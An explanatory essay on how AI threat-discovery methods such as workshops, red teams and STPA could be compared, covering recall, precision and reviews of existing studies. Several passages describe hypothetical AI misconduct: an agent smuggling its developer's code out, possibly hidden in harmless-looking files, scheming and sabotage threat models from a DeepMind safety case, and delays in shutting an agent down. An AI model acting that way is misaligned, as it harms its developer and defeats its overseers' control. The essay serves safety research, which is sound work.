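# Why controlled comparisons of AI threat-discovery methods are rarely run

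## What is a threat-discovery method, and what would a controlled comparison of two look like?

A threat-discovery method is any repeatable procedure for listing the ways an AI system could cause serious harm. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers all use such procedures. Some take an afternoon of discussion, while others are engineering analyses that run for months. Each produces a list of harm pathways, which are sequences of steps by which a system's behaviour, or somebody's use of it, leads to a specified harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents several pathways as flowcharts. One begins with a model that has the capabilities needed for a biological weapon, passes through the release of the weapon and ends in mass casualties.

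Suppose an AI company plans to give its researchers an AI agent, a language model that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agent will run experiments, read and write files in the company's code repository and search the web. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analysed a very similar deployment. The company gives two teams the same brief, which describes the system, its setting and the harms of concern. One team holds an open workshop and returns the next day with 40 pathways to harm. The other uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis in which analysts examine every control action in a system and work out how it could become unsafe. That team returns after three weeks with 110 pathways.

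STPA's higher count in this invented example could have several explanations other than a better method. The second team may have had better people, or the first team might also have reached 110 given three weeks. Half of the 110 threats might be impossible in this system. Whoever counted the threats may have known which method produced each list and favored the one with more impressive diagrams. A controlled comparison is a test that rules out these other explanations, which is necessary before anyone can say that one method did better.

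### The main families of method

The most common method in AI is probably the open workshop, in which people who know the system or the harm meet and say what could go wrong. Mylius found that the safety frameworks AI developers publish mention workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic procedure for identifying hazards. A facilitator can add a little structure to a workshop. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, recommends the fishbone method, in which a group draws a diagram backwards from a risk to its sources by repeatedly asking how each step might occur.

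In a red-team exercise, participants attack a system as an adversary would, to find its vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as an advantage that a red team, unlike a fixed test, can adapt its attacks to the system. A red team needs a system to attack, so it could join the comparison above only if the company supplied a working agent along with the brief.

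Expert panels follow a set procedure instead of relying on open conversation. In the Delphi technique, the organisers send experts a series of questionnaires, which they can answer remotely and anonymously so that the loudest person has less influence. Koessler and Schuett describe the judgements it collects as mostly forecasts. Delphi panels usually rate the likelihood of events that others have already listed, so asking one to come up with pathways is a slightly unusual use of the technique.

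A taxonomy is a ready-made classification of risks. A team uses it as a checklist, asking whether each category applies to the system in the brief. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies, partly because many other techniques use them as inputs. But a team working down a list is unlikely to find risks that aren't on it.

Structured hazard analysis comes from safety engineering. Analysts break the system down on paper and question each part in a fixed order. In a Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers have long used, they state what the designers intended at each point in a process and look for deviations. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against HAZOP for their study of AI coding agents, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, because it assumes a clear design intent at every point and doesn't account for an adversary.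 STPA belongs to the same family but is based on the idea that components can interact to cause an accident even when they all work as designed.

### The four stages of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the analysis into four stages.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as the theft of proprietary code, and draw a boundary around the system. Then they list hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. "The agent sends confidential code to outsiders" is a hazard. "The output filter crashed" is only a possible cause of one, because it refers to a single component. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.

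2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI model. The diagram shows the commands that each controller can give and the feedback it gets in return. In the example, the security team can shut the agent down, a monitoring program reports suspicious behaviour to that team, and the agent is itself a controller, since it issues commands to the code repository.

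3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly or when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. A shutdown order that never comes is one entry. A shutdown order that comes an hour after the code has left the building is another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out wrong timing and wrong duration as especially hard to deal with in AI, because an AI system and its human controllers can work at such different speeds.

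4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Here the analysts work out why an unsafe control action might happen. The security team may order the shutdown late because the monitor's report sat in a queue, or because a manager had to approve it first. They also look for cases in which the right command goes out and nothing carries it out. A finished loss scenario, with its links back to a hazard and a loss, is a harm pathway in all but name.

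These steps break "what could go wrong?" into many small questions, so that analysts can see which ones they have not answered. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) extends this approach to the fourth stage, with a formal structure for scenarios that lets reviewers look for gaps. However, the analysis is complete only relative to the diagram. If analysts leave a controller out of the diagram at the second stage, the later questions will not reveal the pathways that run through it.

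### The five conditions of a controlled comparison

The teams must work from the same brief, because otherwise a difference in what they knew will look like a difference in method. This is hard to arrange, because analysts need a lot of detail to draw a control structure, while a workshop team might never ask for it. Mylius recommends that analysts collect this detail from people around the company who know the system's design. The organisers can either forbid questions or record every answer and pass it to both teams.

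The teams must also be comparable, because otherwise one method may produce a better list only because its team was more capable. Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and different sets of hazards, and they regard this as a normal property of qualitative methods. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that a red team's results depend on who is in the team and what instructions they get. If only one team uses each method, any difference in results may come from the teams as much as from the methods.

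The usual remedy is to assign people at random, as one study outside AI did. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, recruited 21 students who had worked with software in embedded systems and divided them at random into three groups of seven. The students applied STPA and two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, to the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They received design documents for each system and step-by-step instructions for each technique, and wrote their results on paper templates so that the quality of a software tool could not affect the outcome. Random assignment does not remove the need for training, however. Mylius thinks someone already working in system safety could learn STPA within a few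 weeks, and a comparison of STPA beginners with experienced workshop participants would mostly measure the difference in experience.

The third condition is equal effort, because otherwise the benefit of extra hours could be mistaken for that of a better method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that STPA identified more distinct safety requirements than the older techniques, but took longer when used by people with little or no experience of it. They measured time rather than holding it fixed, so it is unclear how much of STPA's lead came from the extra hours. The difference in time could be far larger at an AI company. Few workshops last more than a day or two, but Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months.

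STPA squeezed into a single day no longer seems to be STPA, so it is fairer to extend the shorter method, for instance by letting the workshop team meet repeatedly until it has spent as many hours as the STPA team. Effort also has to include help from machines, because equal hours don't mean equal effort if only one team has that help. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, had a language model generate candidate loss scenarios and a second instance sort them into types.

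Independent work means that neither team sees the other's list, or talks to its members, before both have finished. Otherwise, ideas pass between the teams and one method gets credit for what the other found. Analysts routinely break this condition, for good reasons. Mylius, for example, took the hazards for his STPA from a threat model he assumed already existed. That is a sensible way to run a safety analysis, but it cannot show what STPA would have found alone.

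The last condition is blind scoring, which means that the people who judge the entries must not know which method produced them. Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation of STPA against the traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios that those methods found and many more, and took much less time. The claim about time is hard to reconcile with what Abdulkhaleq and Wagner saw among their students. Leveson developed STPA, and she and Thomas refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops for details of the evaluations. They may well be right about what STPA finds, but scorers have to decide whether an oddly worded entry is a real pathway and whether it is new, and a scorer who knows which method produced it can lean toward the result they hope for.

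To hide which method produced each list, someone not involved in the scoring would first have to rewrite both lists in one plain format without adding or losing anything. Removing the teams' names isn't enough, because STPA entries carry codes and cross-references to hazards, while workshop entries tend to look like whiteboard notes, and any scorer could tell them apart at a glance.

### Recall and precision

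Once the scorers have the lists, they need two measures. Recall is the share of the pathways on the scoring list that a method found. Precision is the share of a method's reported pathways that the scorers judge to be real. A team can improve either at the expense of the other. Writing down everything it can imagine raises its recall and lowers its precision, while reporting only the three pathways it is sure of raises its precision and lowers its recall. So a comparison has to report both. A simple count measures neither. The invented totals of 40 and 110 are counts, and so is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's measure of effectiveness, the number of different safety requirements that participants identified with a technique.

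Judging whether a pathway is real requires knowledge of the system. Carlucci and colleagues rejected one of their own candidates, in which code leaks out through side effects of the agent's work, because the controls they had assumed made it unrealistic. They did not confirm that the remaining pathways occur in practice, since that would require operational data that only developers have. Recall is even harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the real pathways for an AI system, so any recall figure depends on a substitute for that list.

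### What happens to a pathway that nobody lists

Developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Chin notes that their safety frameworks treat certain capabilities as precursors to risk and assess models for them. Each test starts with someone imagining a pathway to harm, such as a novice making a pathogen with a model's help. The developer works out which capability the model would need, evaluators write a test for it, and the result helps decide which safeguards the model gets. If nobody imagines a pathway, nobody writes a test for it, and good results on the other tests don't show that one is missing. Bengio and colleagues likewise point out that a red team that finds no risk has not established that the risk is low.

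Testing the model also cannot reveal some pathways. Carlucci and colleagues found weaknesses in the arrangements around the agent, such as delays in getting a shutdown order through, and argue that neither capability evaluations nor tests of a model's tendencies would have revealed them.

This matters only up to a point. Continuous monitoring and access controls can stop some harms that nobody foresaw, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a pathway that a method fails to list may still be blocked. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques together, and a company that could run every method on every system would have little need to know which is best. But experts' time is limited, and to choose even two methods sensibly, a company would need to know how much the second finds that the first misses.

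## What comparisons have been made on AI so far?

There is very little evidence from AI on how much one threat-discovery method adds to another. A search of arXiv, a server where AI researchers post their papers, found no head-to-head test of methods for finding pathways to severe harms. The search was a single query and did not cover journals, conference proceedings or company reports, so a published test may exist elsewhere. A company could also have run one and kept the results private.

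Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) also write, in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, that few studies have examined how structured brainstorming could help people assess the impacts of AI. They reviewed eight AI-based tools for the task, all of which assist individuals and do not account for how teams work together. One of these tools, AHA!, uses language models to generate examples of how a system's failures could harm different people (*RiskLens*, 2026).

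The situation in security is much the same. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier attempts to adapt threat modelling, the practice of working out how an attacker could harm a system, to AI. Two of the attempts built on STRIDE, a method that checks a system diagram against six classes of threat. Their developers tried each on a single example and did not examine how users coped with it.

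The closest studies all lack at least one condition of a controlled comparison, apart from exercises in which organisers plant a flaw for teams to find.

### Adding to somebody else's analysis

In 2025 Korbak and colleagues published a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The sketch dealt with an AI agent that might try to smuggle its developer's code out of the company. Mylius applied STPA to the same scenario and reported technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit.

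He analysed only part of the system. He listed six losses and pursued one, then took one of 18 hazards and followed four unsafe control actions through to loss scenarios. He picked those four to show a range of causes and doesn't claim that they matter more than the others. This is a good way to demonstrate a method, but it leaves no STPA total to compare with a total for the sketch.

The bigger difficulty is that Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, as Mylius acknowledges. They may have thought of some of the missing causes and left them out. Mylius also had their sketch to build on. Nobody gave a workshop team the same sketch and the same number of hours, so we can't tell whether STPA or a second look produced the additions. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. His analysis supports the claim that STPA can identify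 such causes, but he didn't test whether an unstructured method would miss them. He says that other systematic approaches might arrive at similar results.

He recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA in a pilot study. One or two people would choose a threat model that worries the company and carry out an STPA on it. The company would then compare the results with the risks its current techniques had identified. If STPA had found something new, staff would assess its impact, develop mitigations and repeat the analysis to check that the mitigations worked. The company would track the cost throughout the pilot, then weigh it against the number of new loss scenarios and the severity of the associated losses.

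This would be much more informative than the demonstration, since a company's working list of risks is a fairer comparison than a sketch. But the scoring favours STPA, because it counts scenarios that only STPA finds as successes and ignores those that only the current techniques found. The analysts would also start from the company's existing threat model, so the two lists would not be independent. If the company's list came from a two-day workshop, some of STPA's additions would probably reflect the extra weeks of work.

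An external review of a safety case followed the same order of events but involved more people. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks them.

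In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case, roughly four person-months in total. Each reviewer first read it alone and noted any doubts. Later the group brainstormed pathways to severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. DeepMind had described three threat models, all kinds of sabotage by the AI. The reviewers added pathways that need little stealth, and some that don't need a misaligned model at all, such as staff relying on AI so heavily that they no longer understand what it is doing.

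It is hard to say how many of these additions DeepMind had missed. The reviewers could not tell whether the company meant its case to cover harm from mistakes, so some of their pathways may lie outside its scope. They also had only the published documents, and DeepMind may have a fuller hazard analysis that it has not released. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is sensible in a review because it counteracts the developer's bias, but a comparison would need someone more neutral to decide which pathways were real. Everyone had also read DeepMind's case before the brainstorm, so the exercise can't show what six outsiders would have found from a brief alone, including whether they would have come up with DeepMind's three threat models.

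Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do their own pathway analysis and compare it with the developer's. They add that reviewers who do their own assessment first avoid being swayed by the developer's views. Working in that order would produce two independent lists of pathways for one system, although the developer would still have far more information than the reviewers.

An appendix to the review describes how, at the end of the project, the team went back to the doubts its members had written down on first reading. Their pooled notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed in the structured review, which took another six weeks. The notes also contained a few significant points that did not appear in the structured review. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more on first reading.

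The same people tried an unstructured approach and then a structured one, and the unstructured one did surprisingly well. This is weak evidence, because the team had studied the structured method the week before the first, unstructured reading, and the team's notes were about flaws in an argument, not pathways to harm. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more structured method will find more, and it suggests that experience could easily matter more than the choice of method.

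### Scoring against experts and incidents

A reference list of threats allows researchers to measure what people miss as well as what they add. Von der Assen and colleagues had one when they tested ThreatFinderAI. Users of this tool draw a diagram of an AI system, and the software looks up known threats to each component in public catalogues. The test used the plans for a real healthcare platform that would store clinical data and train models on it. Four experts (two in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science) analysed the platform by hand and listed 44 threats.

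Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, learned about the platform and tried to recreate the experts' threat model with the tool. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. The experts judged that four of the seven had identified all the relevant threats. The four included a pharmacist and both participants with data science degrees.

This suggests perfect recall for more than half the participants, but the tool made that much easier to achieve because its catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. Participants only had to recognise the right entries and keep them. Anyone who kept all 96 would have had full recall, but only 46 per cent precision if the other 52 did not apply to the platform. Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but give no figure for precision.

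The test also had no control group. Testing seven similar people with the same catalogues but no tool would have shown how much the software contributed. The result shows only that some novices can pick known threats out of a long list when software narrows it down for them. A threat that the experts missed and the catalogues omitted could not have affected anyone's score.

Records of real harm provide a reference list that does not depend on an expert's imagination. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used such records to look for blind spots. It drew on three collections. The first was the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documentation pages for models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of roughly 460,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risk. The second collection, used for researchers' views, was the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967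 risks from 43 published frameworks. The third was the AI Incident Database, with 869 incidents drawn from media reports. A language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories, and the team compared the share of each collection in each category.

| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
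| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The gap for developers is striking, but the percentages measure how much of a list is about each kind of risk, rather than how many of the existing risks were found. A researcher could describe every known type of fraud and still have a low percentage for malicious use by writing more about other subjects. About 85 per cent of the cards with a risk section contained no substantive information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. This is evidence that developers write little down, but they may well know of more risks than they report.

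The developers and researchers were also answering different questions. A model card concerns one model, while most of the frameworks in the repository concern AI in general. The comparison doesn't involve any particular method either, because both groups could have identified risks however they liked.

Incidents could still be useful for scoring methods on familiar harms. A team could analyse a system from a brief written before its release, and scorers could then compare the threats the team listed with what went wrong. This is much less promising for severe harms. An incident database cannot contain a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and Rao and colleagues note that slow, systemic harms that do occur are less likely to reach the news.

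### Workshops with a control group

Researchers who study everyday harms have come much closer to a controlled comparison. Govers and colleagues tested three workshop methods. In the Futures Wheel, participants write a development in the middle of a page and repeatedly ask what would happen next, adding rings of consequences. In Empathy Mapping, they choose someone the system affects and fill in what that person sees, hears, thinks, feels, says and does. The control was free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas. Teams of four to seven people, each a mix of company staff, researchers and students, applied one of these methods to a companion chatbot. Half the conditions included an AI assistant. Outside raters scored every entry for qualities such as plausibility, severity and novelty.

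Govers and colleagues reported that the structured methods had "a clear advantage" over free-form brainstorming, so they dropped the free-form method from a second set of workshops, on an AI system for allocating kidneys to transplant patients. This is the closest thing to evidence on how rival methods compare, but it rests on very few teams. The first set of workshops, on the chatbot, had six combinations of method and AI assistance, and the second had four. Since there were ten workshops altogether, each combination seems to have had a single team. The chatbot comparison would then be between four structured teams and two free-form teams, and one unusually good or bad team could account for much of the difference. Rating many entries does not solve this problem, because all the entries from one team share its strengths and blind spots.

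*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a study of 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, who worked in 11 teams. Every team used the Futures Wheel to analyse a companion chatbot, starting from one of two randomly assigned lists of risks. Five teams received a list brainstormed by AI practitioners, and six received an equally long list generated by a network of language models, each playing a stakeholder such as a parent or a regulator. Teams with the machine-generated list went on to identify more risks overall, particularly systemic risks and those arising from how people interact with a chatbot.

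This study has the best design of the group because it used random assignment, a common brief and several teams on each side. But all 11 teams used the same method, and only the starting list varied. Zhou and colleagues also built the tool that performed better, and their main measure was a simple count of risks.

An earlier stage of the same project came closer to measuring recall. In eight 105-minute workshops, 45 practitioners listed 244 risks without any starting list. Zhou and colleagues compared these with the output of their own system and of simpler language-model set-ups. The combined output of all the systems matched only 108 of the practitioners' risks, a recall of 44 per cent if the practitioners' list is taken as the reference.

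The team then evaluated the systems only on the matched risks. This seems a strange choice for tools meant to find what people overlook, since a real risk that no practitioner had raised could not improve a system's score.

Unreliable scoring can undermine even a well-designed comparison. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that shows people incident reports related to the AI application they are building and helps them explore whom it might harm. Its user study compared three tools by having participants list harms before and after using one. Three raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was. Their average agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If raters barely agree on which harms are severe, their scores can't reliably show that one tool leads people to more severe harms than another. Govers and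 colleagues report much better agreement, at 0.71, but their statistic measures whether raters put entries in a similar order, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### From chatbots to severe harms

The best designs concern companion chatbots because many people use chatbots and can say something sensible about what might go wrong with them. These participants are also inexpensive to recruit. Govers and colleagues paid theirs £20 each. A comparison on biological weapons or sabotage by an AI agent would need people with rare knowledge on every team, and others with that knowledge to score the results.

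The findings about everyday harms may not carry over to more specialised subjects. In the chatbot workshops, teams with an AI assistant produced 48 per cent more entries than teams without one, and raters scored them higher on six of eight measures of quality. For the kidney system, the increase was 22 per cent, and quality improved on only a few measures. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI may be less helpful where a task calls for deep expertise. They used GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, and a newer model might well do better. Still, the same assistant's effect differed between the two systems, and the advantage of structured methods could also change with the subject. Specialists might need less prompting from a structured method, or they might need more because they are used to looking in particular places. No free-form team worked on the kidney system, so it isn't clear whether structured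 methods have an advantage even there.

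## Why can nobody say how many pathways a method missed?

To count the pathways that a method missed, scorers would have to know how many there were to find. That number appears in only one of the two main measures:

Recall = real pathways the method found ÷ all real pathways for the brief

Precision = real pathways the method found ÷ all pathways the method reported

The denominator of precision is the length of the team's own list, but recall requires the ground truth, the complete list of real pathways, which nobody has for an AI system. A team that finds 20 real pathways has a recall of 80 per cent if there are 25 in total and 10 per cent if there are 200, and it can't tell from its own list which is the case.

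Analysts have a similar problem deciding whether they have finished. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) write in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* that threat analysis in software security has no agreed point of completion, so practitioners waste time rechecking the material to make sure they haven't missed anything important. Mylius argues that it is hard to verify how complete an analysis is unless the method is systematic, but even a systematic analysis such as STPA can only be complete relative to its diagram.

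### Four substitutes for the full list

Estimating recall requires a substitute list for the ground truth. A company's own records are unlikely to be enough, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). That leaves four main options: an expert's reference list, the pooled findings of all the teams, incident records, and pathways the organisers planted.

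Security researchers often compare a threat model with an expert's. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts may disagree, work at different levels of detail or miss relevant threats. As in the ThreatFinderAI test, a real pathway that the expert overlooked can't raise anyone's recall. If the scorers treat everything outside the expert's list as wrong, a team that reports such a pathway also loses precision. This scoring favours methods that lead people to think like the expert.

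Choosing a very experienced expert may not solve this. Jouko Suokas, a Finnish researcher who evaluated safety analyses of industrial plants in the 1980s, found in one case that the most experienced practitioner identified the fewest hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome report this result in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), a paper on hazard lists from a British defence project.

Experts may also be unwilling to check a list. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that had listed how each step in using two antibiotics could fail. The researchers asked 56 other health professionals to comment on the results, and three did, all senior doctors. One named important failures that the teams had left out, such as those involving allergy checks. Another was content with the list as it stood. If only that doctor had replied,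 the reviewers' comments would have given no sign that anything was missing.

Several teams can analyse the same brief and pool their findings. Suppose Team A finds 20 pathways and Team B finds 25, with 10 in common. The pool contains 35 pathways, since the shared ones count once, and Team A's recall, its share of the pool, is 20 out of 35, or 57 per cent. If a third team adds 15 pathways that neither of the others found, the pool grows to 50 and Team A's recall falls to 40 per cent, even though its list has not changed.

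Measuring recall against a pool tends to overstate it for every team, because the pool leaves out the pathways they all missed. If every entry in the pool is real, Team A's true recall is at most 40 per cent. Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because a study with two teams will usually produce higher scores than a study with six.

The pool is more useful for ranking teams. Team A found four-fifths as many pathways as Team B, whether the total is 35, 50 or 500. So organisers can work out which team found more real pathways without knowing the total, provided they can tell which entries are real and count them consistently. They still can't tell whether the better team found most of the pathways or only a small fraction.

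The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of the total. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag some animals, release them and see what proportion of a second catch has tags. Caseley and colleagues apply it to hazards with the formula:

Estimated total = (first team's findings × second team's findings) ÷ findings in common

For Teams A and B, this gives 20 × 25 ÷ 10, or 50 pathways. Together the teams found 35, so the estimate implies that they both missed 15. The third team's 15 additions would account for all of these, and any new finding from a fourth team would show that the estimate was too low.

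Capture-recapture assumes that the teams work independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team lists 30 hazards and a second team lists 20, all of which are also on the first team's list. The formula puts the total at 30, which would mean the first team found everything. But the second team may have searched only briefly and found just the obvious hazards, which the first team was bound to find too.

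AI teams would probably have this problem, because many specialists have read the same papers and worry about the same scenarios. Their lists would overlap heavily, and the estimate would be too low. Two very different methods could make the estimate too high. If one team looks only at technical faults and the other only at management failures, their lists will have little in common and the formula will give a huge total, or no answer if the lists don't overlap at all.

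**Incident records.** Incident reports can reveal failures that every team missed. Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' lists with three years of reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed, a recall of 59 per cent. Seven of the nine missed incidents involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Neither team had listed omitted doses, so pooling their findings would not have revealed the gap. The incidents had happened before the teams met, so the information was already in the hospitals' database. In a similar check on lung radiotherapy at a British centre, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that the analysis had missed 13 of 38 incidents.

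But incident records are far from complete. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital reporting system detected only about 6 per cent of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patient records. Frequent, minor problems are also more likely to be recorded. Reporters rated the incidents that matched the teams' lists as causing no harm or minor harm, while the teams had expected most of the same failures to be considerably more serious. The teams may have exaggerated the severity, but three years of reports from two hospitals would probably not include the worst outcomes.

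Good safety work also biases the records. If a team foresees a pathway and the company blocks it, no incident follows and the team gets no credit. The incidents that happen tend to be those the team missed, so its recall looks worse than it was.

**Planted pathways.** These are known flaws that organisers build into the test material, so that at least part of the full list is certain.

### Suokas's three measures

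Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, evaluated two methods, one of which was HAZOP, the technique that looks for deviations from what a process's designers intended. He used three measures, each with a different reference list. In the form that Caseley and colleagues give, they are:

Reliability = hazards one person or team found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment

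Coverage = hazards the method found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for

Validity = hazards in accident reports that the method found ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Reliability is a team's recall against the pooled findings of all the teams. Team A's fell from 57 per cent with two teams to 40 per cent with three. Coverage also uses findings from the experiment, but leaves out hazards that the method was never designed to find. The coverage of Team A's method would stay at 57 per cent if the method dealt only with technical faults and the third team's 15 additions were all management failures. Coverage is a reasonable way to judge whether a method does what its designers intended. But it can mislead a company choosing between methods, because a method designed to find very few kinds of hazard can still have excellent coverage.

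Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP had a coverage of 89 per cent and a validity of 71 per cent in Suokas's studies. It isn't clear how much of the difference reflects a failure of the method, because accident reports can include hazards outside HAZOP's intended scope, which count towards validity but not coverage.

The reliability results may be more relevant to AI. Caseley and colleagues report that reliability for hazards reached 100 per cent in only one of Suokas's three HAZOP studies. Reliability fell as low as 50 per cent once he counted the events that lead to accidents and the permanent weaknesses that contribute to them. A harm pathway is a sequence of steps, so finding one is closer to this harder task than to naming a hazard.

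In a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) assessed HAZOP and three other methods using descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They found a total validity of 55 per cent, with 66 per cent for the physical parts of a plant, 49 per cent for human actions and 33 per cent for management and information. These figures are fairly uncertain because Suokas and Pyy were judging what the methods would have found if analysts had applied them to a whole plant. That is difficult to judge after an accident, when the causes often look obvious. Still, the low score for management is a concern for AI, because some of the pathways that Carlucci and colleagues found involved the arrangements around an agent, such as slow approval of a shutdown.

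Validity is the most convincing of the three measures because it uses real accidents, but it can't be measured in time to help anyone choose a method for AI. Caseley and colleagues note that accident data often become available only towards the end of a system's life, and that some hazards may never have caused an accident by the time it is retired. A chemical plant can run for decades with much the same equipment, but an AI company may replace a model within a year, before enough incidents have accumulated to score an analysis of it.

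A company would have to wait for a catastrophe to learn whether its workshop had predicted it. Even for lesser harms, Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

Other industries have not solved this problem either. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, wrote that critics often called safety analyses incomplete without a sound basis, because researchers had done so little to evaluate the methods. Eighteen years later, Caseley and colleagues found no further published evidence of industry using his measures. They suggest using capture-recapture to predict validity early, without waiting for accidents, but this depends on the independence assumptions described above.

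### When are two entries the same pathway?

Every recall figure also depends on deciding whether two differently worded entries describe the same pathway. In the defence project that Caseley and colleagues studied, safety auditors had to match the hazard lists of two competing contractors, and their comparisons fell into four classes.

| Class | First contractor | Second contractor |
|---|---|---|
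| 1. Equivalent wording and meaning | Inadvertent operation of a function | The same function inadvertently activated |
| 2. Different wording, same intent | Exposure to excessive noise | High audible noise level |
| 3. One entry against several, or several against several | Stressful working environment; inadequate training; inadequate technical publications | Human error |
| 4. No match | Exposure to excessive vibration | Inadequate ventilation |

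The last row gives two separate examples of hazards that only one contractor listed. Caseley and colleagues found such hazards especially interesting because the other contractor might have missed a hazard common to both designs.

An experienced auditor could deal with the first two classes quickly, but even the noise example takes some judgement. The first contractor was clearly thinking of the operator's hearing. Caseley and colleagues point out that the second contractor's wording could also cover the danger of noise revealing a position to the enemy. If it does, the second contractor's entry contains two hazards and the first contractor's only one.

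The third class caused the most difficulty. Suppose scorers use the first contractor's three entries (bad training, stress and poor manuals) as the reference list and count how many the second contractor found with "Human error". A lenient scorer could count all three, since they all lead to human error, for a recall of 100 per cent. A strict scorer could count none, because an engineer couldn't tell from "Human error" what to fix. A third scorer might count one, for a recall of 33 per cent.

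These decisions can change a study's result. For example, a strict scorer might reject five of the ten matches between Team A and Team B as too loose.

| Matching rule | Entries in common | Pool | Team A's recall against the pool | Estimated total from capture-recapture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 35 | 57% | 50 |
| Strict | 5 | 40 | 50% | 100 |

Team A's recall against the pool changes only a little. But the estimated total doubles, so Team A's recall against that estimate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, even though nobody has found or lost a pathway.

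The rule for matching entries could easily decide a comparison between a workshop and STPA. A workshop team might write "staff fail to stop the agent in time", while STPA analysts might have separate entries for a report stuck in a queue, a manager who is slow to approve a shutdown and a shutdown command that never reaches the agent. A lenient rule would give the workshop credit for all three, but a strict rule would give it none, so STPA would appear to have found three pathways that the workshop missed. Neither rule is obviously right, because the workshop's entry is enough to warn a company that shutdown might be too slow, but an engineer would need STPA's more detailed entries to fix the problem.

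The same difficulty remains when organisers know which flaws a system contains. Adamov and colleagues had an expert mark a flaw as covered if at least one threat on a team's or tool's list described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable. They acknowledge that this still requires judgement. Organisers could reduce the arbitrariness by fixing the rule before they see any lists and reporting scores under both a strict and a lenient version. If the two versions rank the methods differently, the study hasn't shown which method is better.

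### Which entries are real?

Like recall, precision is hard to measure. The number of reported pathways is known, but scorers still have to decide which of them are real, and it is hard to refute a pathway that has not happened yet. If someone claims that an AI agent could leak code by hiding it in harmless-looking files, a year without such a leak does not prove them wrong.

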